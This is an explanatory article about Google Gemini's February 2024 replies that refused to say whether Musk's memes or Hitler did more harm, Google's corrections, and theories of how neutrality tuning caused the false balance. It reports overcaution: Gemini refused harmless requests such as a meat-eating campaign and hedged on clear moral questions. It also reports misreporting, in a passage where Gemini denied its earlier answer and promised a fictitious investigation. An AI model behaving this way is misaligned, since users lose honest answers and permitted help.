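# Google Gemini's refusal to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler did more harm

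## The question, the answers and who posted them, February 2024

In late February 2024, users asked Gemini, Google's public chatbot, "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" The question referred to Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say". It mentioned that Hitler's actions had killed millions of people, but left the verdict to each reader. Nate Silver, the American statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, tried the question on 25 February and got much the same reply. He posted it on X and demanded that Google shut the chatbot down.

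The exchange became the best known of a series of replies in which Gemini would not choose between two things that almost everyone finds easy to rank. Press critics have long called this fault "false balance", which means presenting two sides as comparable when the facts clearly favour one.

### Why people were testing Gemini

Google launched a chatbot called Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini on 8 February 2024, according to Wikipedia's article *Google Gemini*. (The language models that run the app are also called Gemini.) Within two weeks the app drew criticism, at first for its images. Users who asked for America's Founding Fathers got black men in some of the images. Others got a woman as pope or a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, and requests for white people often failed, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Google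 paused the generation of images of people on 22 February. *Incident 645*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, collects 35 press reports. By the time of the pause, attention had already shifted to what the chatbot wrote, according to The Economist's *Is Google's Gemini chatbot woke by accident, or by design?* (2024).

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. The Dispatch, an American political magazine, gives the example of "Tom Brady threw the", after which a well-trained model will rate "football" as more likely than "pineapple". A model with only this skill makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions, as many web pages do. Developers therefore train the model further to shape how it answers, which is called tuning (or fine-tuning). In one common form, people compare several replies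 to the same question and mark the better one, and the developers then adjust the model to make replies of the preferred kind more probable. A manner that raters reward on one topic can spread to others, so tuning can affect an answer about Hitler even if nobody wrote a rule about him.

The same process explains why two people can ask the same question and get different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a chatbot usually picks a word using those probabilities, with some randomness, instead of always taking the most likely one. One different word near the start can change the rest of the reply. Suppose, for illustration, that a model hedges on a question seven times in ten and gives a plain verdict the other three. If a hundred people ask, about thirty get a plain verdict and have no reason to post it. Gemini showed users this variation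 at the time by offering three drafts per question, as a review by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, mentions. Answers could also change because Google could alter the app from one day to the next.

A screenshot, if genuine, shows that Gemini could produce a given answer, but it is little evidence of how often Gemini did so. Replication, which means asking the chatbot the same question again to see whether it gives a similar answer, is therefore very important in what follows.

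### The answers in order

On 21 February, Silver compared Gemini's answer to a question about Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, with that of ChatGPT, OpenAI's rival chatbot. He likened Gemini's politics to those of "the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors", the legislature of a famously left-wing city. Douthat (2024) repeated the line three days later in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a *New York Times* column. According to The Economist, Gemini replied that the conflict in Gaza is "complex" when asked whether Hamas is a terrorist organisation. The United States and the European Union both list Hamas as one, so Gemini could have given a factual reply without taking a side.

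Gemini gave a worse answer about the same war a day later, on 22 February, when researchers at the Media Research Center, a conservative press watchdog, asked whether Hamas had committed rape in its attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. It replied that there were "competing narratives", that nobody had independently verified the allegations, and that one should "consider all sides of the issue before forming an opinion". The lawyer Marina Medvin also asked that morning, and Gemini told her there was "no definitive proof". Yet the *New York Times* had published an investigation two months earlier that identified at least seven places where attackers appeared to have sexually assaulted or mutilated Israeli women and girls. Legal Insurrection's *Google's Gemini AI Tool Equivocates on Hamas Rapes, Claims 'Competing Narratives'* contrasts the replies with that evidence. Gemini hedged about the facts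 here, which it did not do in the Musk case.

Two more answers appeared on Friday 23 February, and Fox News reported both in detail. Sean Davis, who runs the conservative magazine *The Federalist*, asked which public figure was "responsible for more harm to the world", Libs of TikTok or Stalin. Libs of TikTok is a social media account that reposts liberals' videos to mock them. Gemini replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that question", but added that both had had "a significant impact on the world" and that it was "difficult to say definitively" which had caused more harm.

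The same day, Frank McCormick, a conservative commentator who posts as Chalkboard Heresy, asked Gemini whether pedophilia is wrong. Gemini replied that the question needed "a nuanced answer that goes beyond a simple yes or no" and distinguished attraction from action, saying that people cannot choose whom they are attracted to but that "attractions are not actions". That distinction is reasonable, and clinicians draw it too. The problem was the opening, which told readers who wanted to know whether child abuse is wrong that the matter is complicated.

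Fox reran both questions, which few others did that week. When its reporters tried Davis's prompt on Saturday 24 February, Gemini called it "a complex question with no easy answer". This reply was, if anything, worse than the one Davis had posted. It said only that both parties "have been accused of causing harm", and it described Stalin as a dictator who had ruled for over 30 years but did not mention the people he killed. Fox asked the pedophilia question twice. The first reply was a short paragraph about a mental health condition, with no moral judgement. The second was another apology for being unable to answer, followed immediately by the statement that pedophilia "is never right". Fox had therefore reproduced one of the two disputed replies, while the other changed between its attempts. Google disowned both disputed replies that Saturday, without suggesting that anyone had forged them.

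The Musk question spread the next day, Sunday 25 February, as did a variant from Alex Cohen, another X user, who posted two comparisons side by side. Gemini called a comparison of Hitler with Barack Obama "inappropriate", but a comparison of Hitler with Musk was "complex and requires careful consideration". Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* quotes more of the second reply, in which Musk and Hitler "both have had significant negative impacts in different ways". People dispute what the contrast proves about Google, but it at least shows that Gemini could reject a comparison with Hitler.

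Gemini gave similar answers to several other questions in the same days. NPR reports that when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it replied that "both have had negative consequences". Ajit Pai, who had repealed the American net neutrality rules as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, asked how he compared with Hitler, and Gemini again gave no definite answer. Another user asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former Olympic champion, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The reply, as printed in The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner*, began with "No" and then called the question "a complex one".

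People also complained that Gemini refused some tasks outright instead of hedging. The Economist reports that it would not write a job advertisement for a fossil-fuel lobby group, and according to Brussels Signal it turned down a request for a campaign to promote eating meat. Douthat mentions a journalist for whom it would argue in favour of having no children but not in favour of having many. These refusals fed the same public anger, but they are a different fault, because a user who is refused knows they have no answer, while a user who gets a hedged reply is in effect told that the question is open.

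### Who asked first, and what exactly Gemini replied

Silver was not the first to ask the Musk question, though much of the coverage, including NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance on Elon Musk and Hitler Shocks Internet*, credits it to him. His post, which the technology newsletter Stratechery reproduces with its date, opens with "I was able to replicate this!" and links to somebody else's. Business Today's *Internet is furious because Gemini is unable to answer whether Elon Musk...* (2024) attributes the earlier screenshot to a user called @Frantastic_7, who commented "Absolutely appalling". A post of the Musk question was also up about three hours before Cohen's. That post was probably the original, and @Frantastic_7 is its most likely author.

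Silver ran the second trial and brought the answer to a large audience. His trial adds some evidence, because anyone can fake a screenshot and a well-known statistician with a reputation to lose is a better witness than an anonymous account. But he did not report how many times he had tried, so his post does not show how often Gemini gave that answer.

Press reports also differ slightly on Gemini's wording. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* quotes Gemini, in Silver's screenshot, as unable to say "who definitively impacted society more", and NDTV prints the same words. But Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Google Chatbot Refused to Say Whether Elon Musk Is Better Than Adolf Hitler*, quotes Silver's screenshot as "definitively who negatively impacted society more", and Business Today has nearly that phrase in the reply it links to @Frantastic_7. There were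 most likely two screenshots with different wordings, one from the first poster and one from Silver, and Futurism attributed the first to Silver. This would be an easy mistake, because X displays a quoted post inside the post that quotes it. The Economist's version, in which Gemini found the memes question "difficult to say", seems to mix in the reply that Cohen got. These differences don't change the substance, and small variations in wording are expected from a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random.

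### Reading the reply

The question left very little room for honest doubt. It compared Musk's memes, not his companies, his politics or his management of Twitter, with a man who started a world war and ordered the murder of Europe's Jews. Even someone who thought very badly of the memes could answer it easily. A neutral reply is defensible when informed people disagree about the answer, but this question was not contested in that way.

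Gemini's first sentence nevertheless includes the phrase "not possible to say," which amounts to a false claim that the answer cannot be known. Gemini could have declined to answer on the ground that ranking people is not a chatbot's job, without making any claim about Musk or Hitler.

The next sentence of the answer is factually correct. Hitler's actions "led to the deaths of millions of people", and Musk's tweets had drawn criticism as "insensitive and harmful". But it presents the two as comparable, although the first is a report of deaths and the second a report that some people disapproved. Business Today prints a further passage that doesn't quite answer the question but contains enough to settle it. The passage separates "expressing an opinion" from promoting violence, adds that nobody had shown the tweets to "incite violence or hatred", and repeats that Hitler's actions led directly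 to mass death.

The reply then leaves the judgment to the reader. In BGR's version, it is "up to each individual to decide", there is "no right or wrong answer", and the reader should weigh "all the relevant factors before making a decision". Jewish Business News' *Nate Silver Slams Google's Gemini for Failing to Say Hitler Was Worse* (2024) also includes the "no right or wrong answer" line. People use such phrases for matters of taste or hard personal choices.

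The reply discussed the question but gave no verdict, so headlines saying that Gemini refused to answer were imprecise but forgivable. It would be wrong to describe the reply as denying or minimising Hitler's crimes, because the longer version states them twice. Nor did it state that Musk was as bad as Hitler. The reply created a false balance only by failing to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it had stated correctly.

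Business Today reported that ChatGPT, asked the same question, replied that comparing Musk's memes with Hitler, "who was responsible for the Holocaust and World War II", was not "a fair or reasonable comparison". ChatGPT did not explicitly rank the two either, but its answer made clear that Hitler had done more harm.

### Musk and other readers react

Musk had been attacking Google for days before the question comparing him with Hitler came up. On 22 February he wrote that a "woke mind virus" was killing Western civilisation and had also infected Google's search results, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Escalates His War With Google After Latest AI Accusations*. He shared the libertarians-or-Stalin screenshot and reposted one of the posts that showed Gemini weighing him against Hitler. Business Today reports that he commented "It's scary!!" on those results. He also called it "extremely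 alarming" that Gemini would be central to every Google product, and predicted that unless the people responsible left the company, the bias would only become "less obvious and more pernicious". In response to the misgendering answer, he said that AI "mirrors the mistakes of its creators" and that the only safe course was to make it "maximally truth-seeking". Musk had a stake in the matter, since the question was about him and he was building a competing chatbot, Grok.

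Silver, who was not selling a rival chatbot, was about as harsh. He wrote that Gemini was "several months away from being ready for prime time" and that everyone who had worked on it should "take a long hard look in the mirror". A few people on X questioned why others were upset. One, @nyttypos, did not understand why anyone would "want a bot's view on the subject" of which of two people had been worse for society, and thought chatbots were meant to provide facts.

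## Google's apologies and corrections, February to June 2024

By the time Silver posted his screenshot on Sunday 25 February, Google had apologised for Gemini's pictures and disowned two of its written answers. Google seems never to have apologised specifically for the Musk answer, and it had no comment when reporters asked about it the next day, but Gemini seems to have stopped giving the answer within about two days.

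### What Google said, and about which answers

Google's first statements were about the images. On Wednesday 21 February, Jack Krawczyk, who managed the Gemini product, told Fox News that it was generally good for Gemini to show a wide range of people, but that it was "missing the mark" with historical figures. Google paused pictures of people on Thursday. On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of both the chatbot and Google's search engine, published an apology titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and that Google was sorry the feature had not worked well. He said Gemini had shown a range of people where that made no sense, and had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. He added that Google would test the feature extensively before turning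 it back on.

The post mentioned written answers only near the end, in a warning. Raghavan wrote that Gemini might be unreliable, especially in images or text about current events, evolving news or "hot-button topics", and recommended Google's search engine for these. He said he could not promise that Gemini would never embarrass anyone again, only that Google would act whenever it found a problem. The warning about unreliable facts is useful for questions about recent events, but it fits the Musk answer badly because comparing memes with the Holocaust doesn't require current news. In any case, Raghavan wrote the post two days before the Musk answer spread.

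On Saturday 24 February, a Google spokesperson gave Fox separate statements on two of Gemini's written answers. The spokesperson called the answer on whether pedophilia is wrong "appalling and inappropriate" and said Google was preparing an update so that Gemini would no longer show it. The spokesperson was milder about the comparison of Libs of TikTok with Stalin, saying that "the response got it wrong" and that Google was continuing to improve its systems, but promised no update for that specific answer. The spokesperson admitted fault in both statements without using the word "sorry".

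Google therefore used its strongest words for the pedophilia answer, which was arguably the more defensible of the two. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that answer "totally reasonable" because it distinguished attraction from action. His *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024) treats the question as a "gotcha," to which almost any reply can look terrible in a screenshot. The Stalin answer, which Google only called wrong, could not be defended in this way.

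The Musk answer had spread widely by Monday 26 February, and The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) quotes it. A Google spokeswoman told the paper that Gemini was "built as a creativity and productivity tool" and might not always be accurate or reliable. Google had by then used that sentence, with small changes, three times in four days. She added that Google was quickly addressing cases where Gemini wasn't "responding appropriately". Unlike in Saturday's statements, Google did not concede that any particular answer was wrong, and it had no comment on the exchanges about Stalin and Hitler.

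Google conceded one false balance involving Stalin on Saturday and declined to discuss a very similar one on Monday. The Journal was describing the second, from the question about libertarians, so Google had not gone back on its earlier admission. It is not clear why Google treated the two differently. Perhaps it did not want to rule on every new screenshot, since there were a great many by then.

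### A quotation in the wrong place

NDTV's story is mostly about Gemini's answer on Musk and Hitler. Near the end, it quotes a Google spokesperson, by way of *The Telegraph*, as saying that "the answer reported here is appalling and inappropriate". Some readers came away believing that Google had condemned the Musk answer, because anyone who reads the story from the top will take "the answer" to mean that one.

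The two-sentence Google statement in *The Telegraph* was almost certainly not written about the Musk answer. Fox had received the same words about pedophilia on Saturday, a day before Silver's post. OutKick's *Google Gemini Won't Say Pedophilia Is Wrong* (2024) carries the identical statement, which a spokesperson sent after the article appeared, and the article does not mention Musk. The phrase "the answer reported here" also suggests that the statement was not about Musk, because it refers to whatever the outlet in question had reported and loses its meaning when moved to another story. Google could have sent *The Telegraph* the same statement again about Musk, but the Journal found on Monday that Google had no comment on the Musk answer.

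NDTV also introduces the quotation by saying that Google "had updated the chatbot to fix the responses", but the spokesperson had referred to a single response and to an update still under way. So the quotation is not evidence that Google condemned the Musk answer or announced a correction of it.

### Pichai's memo and Brin's 80%

Investors had noticed the trouble too, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 4% that Monday. On Tuesday evening the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to the staff. The news site Semafor published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024), and Google confirmed that it was genuine.

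Pichai wrote that he wanted to address "problematic text and image responses in the Gemini app". He said that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable", and admitted that "we got it wrong". This is the nearest Google came to apologizing for the Musk answer. Pichai's staff would surely have thought of that answer, the most famous text response of the week, but he did not name any specific response. Albergotti mentions the Musk comparison in the article accompanying the memo, so a hasty reader could easily think Pichai did too. Other reporters described the memo too narrowly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*, told *Fortune*'s readers that it was about Gemini's images.

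In the memo, Pichai promised "structural changes", new product guidelines, a better process for launching products, "robust evals and red-teaming", and technical recommendations. Evals are standard sets of test questions, and red-teaming means having people try to provoke bad answers before the public does. Either could have caught the Musk answer, or at least similar ones. Pichai did not say how anyone would know that the changes had worked. He also gave no dates, though Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's research unit Google DeepMind, had said on Monday that pictures of people should return within a couple of weeks.

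Pichai also wrote that Google was "already seeing a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come back from semi-retirement to work on AI, gave a figure for the improvement on Saturday 2 March, in a filmed talk to developers at AGI House in San Francisco. The fullest record is *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024), but it is a machine-made transcript that renders "ChatGPT, Grok" as "Jiaqi, T, Rock", so Quiroz-Gutierrez's quotations are safer where the two overlap.

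Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly, and that the images had then led people to test the text models much harder. He thought that any company's text model would produce some odd, far-left answers if tested that hard. He also said that Google had not fully understood why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. Anyone who tried Gemini now, he said, would find it "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". He seems to have meant the public app, because he then said that the newer model his audience was trying, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not yet in the app and should not have much of the problem.

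Brin's "80% better" is ambiguous. Suppose Gemini had originally answered 100 of Google's test questions badly. The figure could mean that only 20 bad answers remained, or that 80 of the answers had improved somewhat, in which case Gemini might still have been hedging on most of the 100, only less absurdly. Brin did not say which he meant, how many questions there were, or who judged the replies. Google very probably included the Musk question because it was so notorious, but Brin did not say whether it had.

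The words "that we've covered" in Brin's remark matter more than the arithmetic. If engineers adjust a model until it does well on a list of questions, a good score on that list is weak evidence that it will handle questions nobody has thought of yet. The usual remedy is to keep some questions back while correcting the model and test it on those afterwards. Google may have done so, but Brin didn't mention it, and Gemini's embarrassing failures that week had come from questions its testers had not foreseen.

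### Did Google correct the Musk answer?

Several people asked Gemini the Musk question again in the days after Silver's post, and none reported getting the old answer. The Journal could not reproduce it on Monday 26 February. Al-Sibai, at Futurism, could not reproduce it either, with that question or similar ones, and found that Gemini's answers now allowed a racial slur if it would save the world from nuclear war. Business Insider's *Sergey Brin Says Google 'Definitely Messed Up'*, from early March, reports that Gemini's response called comparing Musk with Hitler "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate".

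Mowshowitz got much the same reply, that the comparison was deeply offensive. When he pressed further, Gemini denied that it would ever have said anything else. After he pasted in the answer Silver had received, it dropped the denial, expressed great concern and promised an investigation. These replies are not evidence of what Google was doing, because a chatbot generates them from its training and the current conversation. Gemini could not look up what it had told Silver or open an investigation.

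The Journal's test is the weakest evidence of a correction because its reporters used Gemini Advanced, the version that cost just under $20 a month and ran on a more powerful model. Nobody had shown that the paid version ever gave the disputed answer, so the absence of that answer on Monday may reflect a difference between the two products rather than a change in either. The other three tests could all have missed the answer by chance if it had been rare to begin with. Nobody had measured how often the old Gemini hedged on this question. Three single attempts would all miss the hedge only about 3% of the time if it hedged seven times in ten, but about a third of the time if it hedged three times in ten.

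Google very probably changed something. The content of the new replies is better evidence of this than their number. Gemini gave Business Insider and Mowshowitz similarly worded replies that flatly rejected the comparison. A few days earlier, users had been posting hedged answers to the same question, such as "not possible to say".

It is harder to tell what Google changed. It could have retrained the model on better answers, or added a written instruction that the model receives with every question. It could also have put a filter in front of the model to catch certain names or phrases, or switched to a newer version for unrelated reasons. Any of these changes could have produced the reply that Business Insider saw. The spokesperson's promise that Gemini would "no longer" show the pedophilia answer is also consistent with any of them, because it describes only the result.

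Some signs suggest that the correction was narrow. On the Tuesday morning, Mowshowitz found that Gemini still would not recommend eating more meat, although it would now write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, which it had earlier refused to do. It also still hedged on simple moral questions. Asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, it replied that this was a complex question. A general fix for hedging should have changed that answer too. Musk wrote that a senior Google executive had telephoned him twice and now expected a fix to take "a few months", according to DT Next's *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming*. Musk is the only source for the call, but the estimate is plausible, because a company can suppress one notorious answer in a day but needs far longer to change the general behaviour that produced it.

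### The senators' letter of June 2024

On 3 June, Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance sent Pichai a letter citing two of Gemini's written answers, the one about Hamas that Silver had posted and the one about Musk's memes and Hitler (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They complained that Google had "still not issued a public statement about the concerning Gemini text outputs" and had given no concrete steps to remedy them.

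Taken literally, the senators' first complaint is wrong. In February, a Google spokesperson told Fox that two written answers were unacceptable or mistaken. Fox printed this, and two days later the Journal carried a more general statement. (Mowshowitz made the same mistake that month when he wrote that Google had no comment on any of the text issues.) But the senators had reason to complain, because Google published nothing about text to match Raghavan's post about images, and its statements to the press did not address either of the answers they cited. Pichai's memo did cover text, as the senators acknowledged, but he addressed it to employees. They also slightly overstated what he had written. He called "some" responses unacceptable, referring to text and images together, while their letter said "many Gemini text outputs".

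The update for the pedophilia answer was a concrete step, and Pichai promised others in his list. Google had not said publicly what, if anything, it had done about the Musk answer.

The senators asked whether Google had known of the problems before release and, if so, why it had released Gemini anyway. They also asked how Google would change Gemini's training, and whether it would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints". Other questions, on users' privacy, data from Reddit and payments to news publishers, had little to do with the Hitler answer. The letter is fairly careful, saying only that Gemini's outputs "appear to misrepresent objective facts". The accompanying press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), claims that the outputs "intentionally disregard" the facts, but the letter offers no evidence of this.

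The senators set no deadline, and neither they nor Google seem to have published a reply, though Google may have sent one. Google did answer Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2025 complaint about defamatory output from Gemma, another of its models, as shown by the angry letter her office released in response (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025).

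## The dispute over why Gemini hedged

The common objection to Gemini's reply was that declining to rank Musk's memes against Hitler is itself a judgment, and a false one. Saying it is impossible to tell which did more harm implies that they are close or that nobody knows enough to separate them, and neither is true. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz could think of only one argument for the other side, that by helping to found OpenAI, Musk started a race that might end in disaster for everyone. Mowshowitz didn't believe it, and it would be irrelevant anyway because the question was only about memes.

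The best reply to the objection is that withholding a verdict differs from giving the verdict "undecided". A librarian who won't tell readers which of two politicians is worse has said nothing about either, if the librarian treats all such requests the same way. But Gemini said that the answer was "not possible to say", and it had called a comparison of Hitler with Obama inappropriate, so it was not treating such requests the same way. Few people defended Gemini's answer as correct. The dispute was about what had caused it, and because Google has not explained the answer, every account of the cause is partly guesswork.

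### The case for a political slant

Silver blamed politics. The New York Post's *Heads should roll over Gemini, therapy culture = sad kids* quotes an essay from his Silver Bulletin newsletter, where he called Gemini's results "heavily inflected with politics" and Google's explanations "pretty close to gaslighting". He wanted Google to explain publicly what had gone wrong and to replace or move staff.

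Silver also accused Google of "deliberately altering the user's language" without telling users. That charge is well founded for images. The Dispatch quotes a hidden instruction that Gemini's image system added to requests, telling the model to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". Somebody must have written that instruction, which makes it Silver's best evidence of intent. But nobody seems to have found a similar instruction about Musk or Hitler, so it doesn't show that Google intended the answer he made famous.

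Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought that Gemini's answers on a range of subjects shared "a consistent viewpoint", which he traced to Google's culture. Gemini refused to help sell a goldfish, called effective accelerationism (a movement in favour of developing AI as fast as possible) a violent ideology, and struggled to choose between Mao and George Washington. Thompson drew on the organisational theorist Edgar Schein's idea that a successful company's assumptions become so habitual that its people can no longer question them. Microsoft's staff, after years of a Windows monopoly, had paraded a mock hearse for the iPhone. Thompson argued that Google's search monopoly had likewise let its staff believe they had an obligation to tell users what to think. He wanted the company to remove employees with a political programme and the managers who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai.

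This is a strong case about Gemini's output as a whole. Mowshowitz added another example: Gemini would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that God endowed people with them. A merely cautious chatbot would have declined both requests. But some of the results he collected fit the theory badly. Gemini wrote a birthday toast for Musk and refused one for Jeff Bezos, who was hardly the more right-wing of the two. (It also refused one for the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson, which fits better.)

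Douthat describes a relaxed reaction to the slant. On this view, Gemini probably did show what some people in Silicon Valley believe, but users would abandon a search engine that gave them such results.

### Fear of criticism, or faulty tuning

When the controversy was still about pictures, Thompson wrote that "the most generous interpretation" of Google's tuning was that the company was scared of criticism, which he thought just as bad. He changed his mind after seeing the written answers, because "overtly expressing those opinions is not timid".

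That point is fair about the answer on accelerationism but weaker about the Musk answer, since "not possible to say" is about as timid as a reply can be. Fear could also have produced the slant, though Thompson treated the two as alternatives. If managers worry more about headlines accusing them of racism than about headlines accusing them of wokeness, their cautious decisions will tend to lean one way even if none of them has a political aim.

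Albergotti thought the affair "isn't really about bias". In his account, Google was hurrying to catch up with its rivals and made technical errors while tuning its models to be less biased, and nobody there wanted Gemini to find a "moral equivalency between Musk and Hitler". He is surely right about the last part, because it is hard to see what anyone at Google could have gained from that answer. But his only evidence is his own "understanding of this saga", and in the memo he published, Pichai conceded that Gemini's responses had "shown bias". The two statements are compatible if Albergotti is talking about intentions and Pichai about results, but an unintended tuning error can still favour one side.

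Albergotti also attributes the fault to "software guardrails" on top of the model rather than to the model itself. This blurs the distinction between a filter, which engineers can remove, and behavior learned in tuning, which is part of the model.

The Dispatch combined the two views. It described "nuanced and complex issue" replies as a known defect of training on human ratings, which can appear when the ratings conflict with what the model learned from the internet. It then argued that left-leaning staff had passed on their outlook during this training, making Gemini more likely to equivocate about anything "coded as right-of-center". This seems plausible, but The Dispatch supports the political claim by citing the politics of Google's employees, without counting Gemini's answers.

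### How training for neutrality could produce the reply

One hypothesis is that Google tuned Gemini to stay neutral on contested questions, and that this neutrality carried over to a question that was not contested. Google has neither confirmed nor denied this, but its own publications show how it could happen.

Google released guidance on Gemini's behaviour on 25 July 2024, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). In one of the documents, *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google says that if a user asks whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better, Gemini should point out that people differ and offer a range of information. If a user wants arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that it was real before mentioning the popular arguments. A companion document, *An overview of the Gemini app*, calls for a wide range of viewpoints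 on questions of opinion about the "best" or "worst" of something, which no authoritative source can settle.

The Musk question is easy to misclassify under these rules. Like the question about the Dakotas, it asks for a ranking of two things, but the facts settle it about as firmly as they settle whether the moon landing happened. A model that had learned to respond to the wording would hedge. However, the guidance appeared five months after the incident, so it is weak evidence of what Google was training Gemini to do in February.

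The same guidance doesn't mention the incident but nearly explains it. It says that models handle unusual questions badly and gives as an example "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?" The answer is common sense, but serious answers rarely appear in the training data because the situation is so unlikely. This example is nearly the misgendering question without the names. The explanation also fits the Musk question, because people have written a great deal about Hitler and about Musk's posts but very little that weighs one against the other. With so little to imitate, a model might well answer the way it usually answers comparisons.

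The hedging could also have come from a step after the tuning. According to the overview, the app drafts several replies, checks each for safety, ranks those that pass and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If the ranking favoured cautious drafts, the app could have shown a hedged reply even when the model had also drafted a direct answer.

Google researchers were working on neutral answers at about this time. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) argued that chatbots are less useful on important subjects when they block controversial questions or answer them with a stock apology. They proposed setting out the main viewpoints instead, as Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy requires. They tuned an older Google model on 80 question-and-answer pairs covering nine topics from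 ProCon, a website that lists arguments for and against. For each question, they gave the model an equal number of arguments from each side, which it turned into a readable reply. This worked well on topics outside the training set.

Equal numbers for each side do no harm in a debate about abortion, but on a lopsided question they would create a false balance before the model started writing. The system could not detect this problem because it treated every question it received as controversial.

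A year later, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a neutral style from a few hundred examples and apply it to new topics. Four writers produced 300 answers on 89 topics, some neutral and some deliberately one-sided, and people scored each for neutrality from 0 to 5. The researchers trained one model to predict these scores, then tuned a second to write answers that the first would score highly. They tested the second model on 1,190 new questions, including leading ones such as "Everyone should back up [topic], right?" An automatic grader rated 99% of its answers neutral, compared with about 80% for the untuned model when instructed to be neutral. The tuned model did just as well on 30 topics missing from its training.

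The choice of topics matters most for the Musk question. Hoffmann and colleagues left out subjects on which there is a scientific consensus and kept only "queries without a clear answer". The model was therefore never trained on questions that deserved a verdict, or tested on whether it would still give one. The 30 new topics were also meant to be controversial, although they included sweatshops, where a perfectly balanced answer is arguably already a fault. The study shows that 300 examples can teach a manner of answering that carries over to new controversies, but not whether it also carries over to uncontroversial questions, which the hypothesis depends on.

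Neither team was tuning Gemini, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that developers should settle several matters before using such methods in a product, including the right definition of neutrality. Their writers worked from Wikipedia's policy, parts of which can conflict. It forbids giving "a false impression of parity", and its example is a sentence that presents Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust and David Irving's dispute of it as if they had equal support. But it also tells editors not to state opinions as facts, so an article may report that somebody called genocide evil but may not itself call it evil. A model that had learned to withhold judgments but not to avoid false parity would write a reply much like the one Silver got.

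A cautious developer might accept the risk because taking sides on a contested question can bring angry headlines, while hedging on a clear one merely annoys a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first mistake carries a penalty of 10, the second a penalty of 1, and the right kind of reply no penalty. If *p* is the chance that a question is contested, the average penalty is 10*p* for a verdict and 1 − *p* for a hedge. Hedging has the lower average penalty when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). A system tuned on these penalties should therefore hedge even on a question that is 90% likely to be clear.

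Suppose a user asks whether Hitler did more harm than a man who posts jokes, and the system puts the chance that this is contested at 2%. The expected penalty is 0.2 for a verdict and 0.98 for a hedge, so the system gives a verdict. If the question instead names Elon Musk, who is alive, politically divisive and often argued about, the estimate might rise to 15%. The expected penalty would then be 1.5 for a verdict and 0.85 for a hedge, so the system would hedge, although the question is no harder. Gemini would not have done this calculation, but the idea is that ratings which penalize one mistake much more than the other could train a model to behave as if it had. On these assumptions, the remedy is to penalize bad hedges more. If the penalty for hedging on a clear question were 5, the system would hedge only when the chance that a question is contested exceeded 1/3, rather than 1/11.

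Political slant can affect the same calculation. Suppose raters object three times as strongly to a verdict that lets a conservative off as to one that lets a liberal off, so that the penalties are 30 and 10. The threshold for conservatives then falls to 1/31, or about 3%. A model would hedge on a question with a 5% chance of being contested if it named a conservative, but give a plain verdict if it named a liberal.

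### Telling caution from slant

If Gemini hedged out of general caution, it would hedge whoever the question named, but if it hedged because of political slant, its hedging would depend on the person's politics. An intermediate possibility, suggested by the example with Musk's name, is that divisive names might set off hedging whichever side they belong to. The rates in this table are invented to show how the predictions differ when a user asks whether a person's jokes did more harm than Hitler.

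| Explanation | Divisive conservative | Divisive liberal | Uncontroversial celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General caution | 70% hedged | 70% hedged | 70% hedged |
| Caution about divisive names | 70% hedged | 70% hedged | 10% hedged |
| Political slant | 70% hedged | 10% hedged | 10% hedged |

Musk's row of screenshots belongs only in the left-hand column, where all three explanations predict the same result. The contrast with Obama seems to belong in the middle column, but it is only weak evidence of slant because it can easily arise by chance. Suppose Gemini hedged half the time on both names. Anyone who asked each question once would have a one in four chance of getting a hedge for Musk and a firm answer for Obama. If ten people tried, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of them got that pair, which is the result worth posting.

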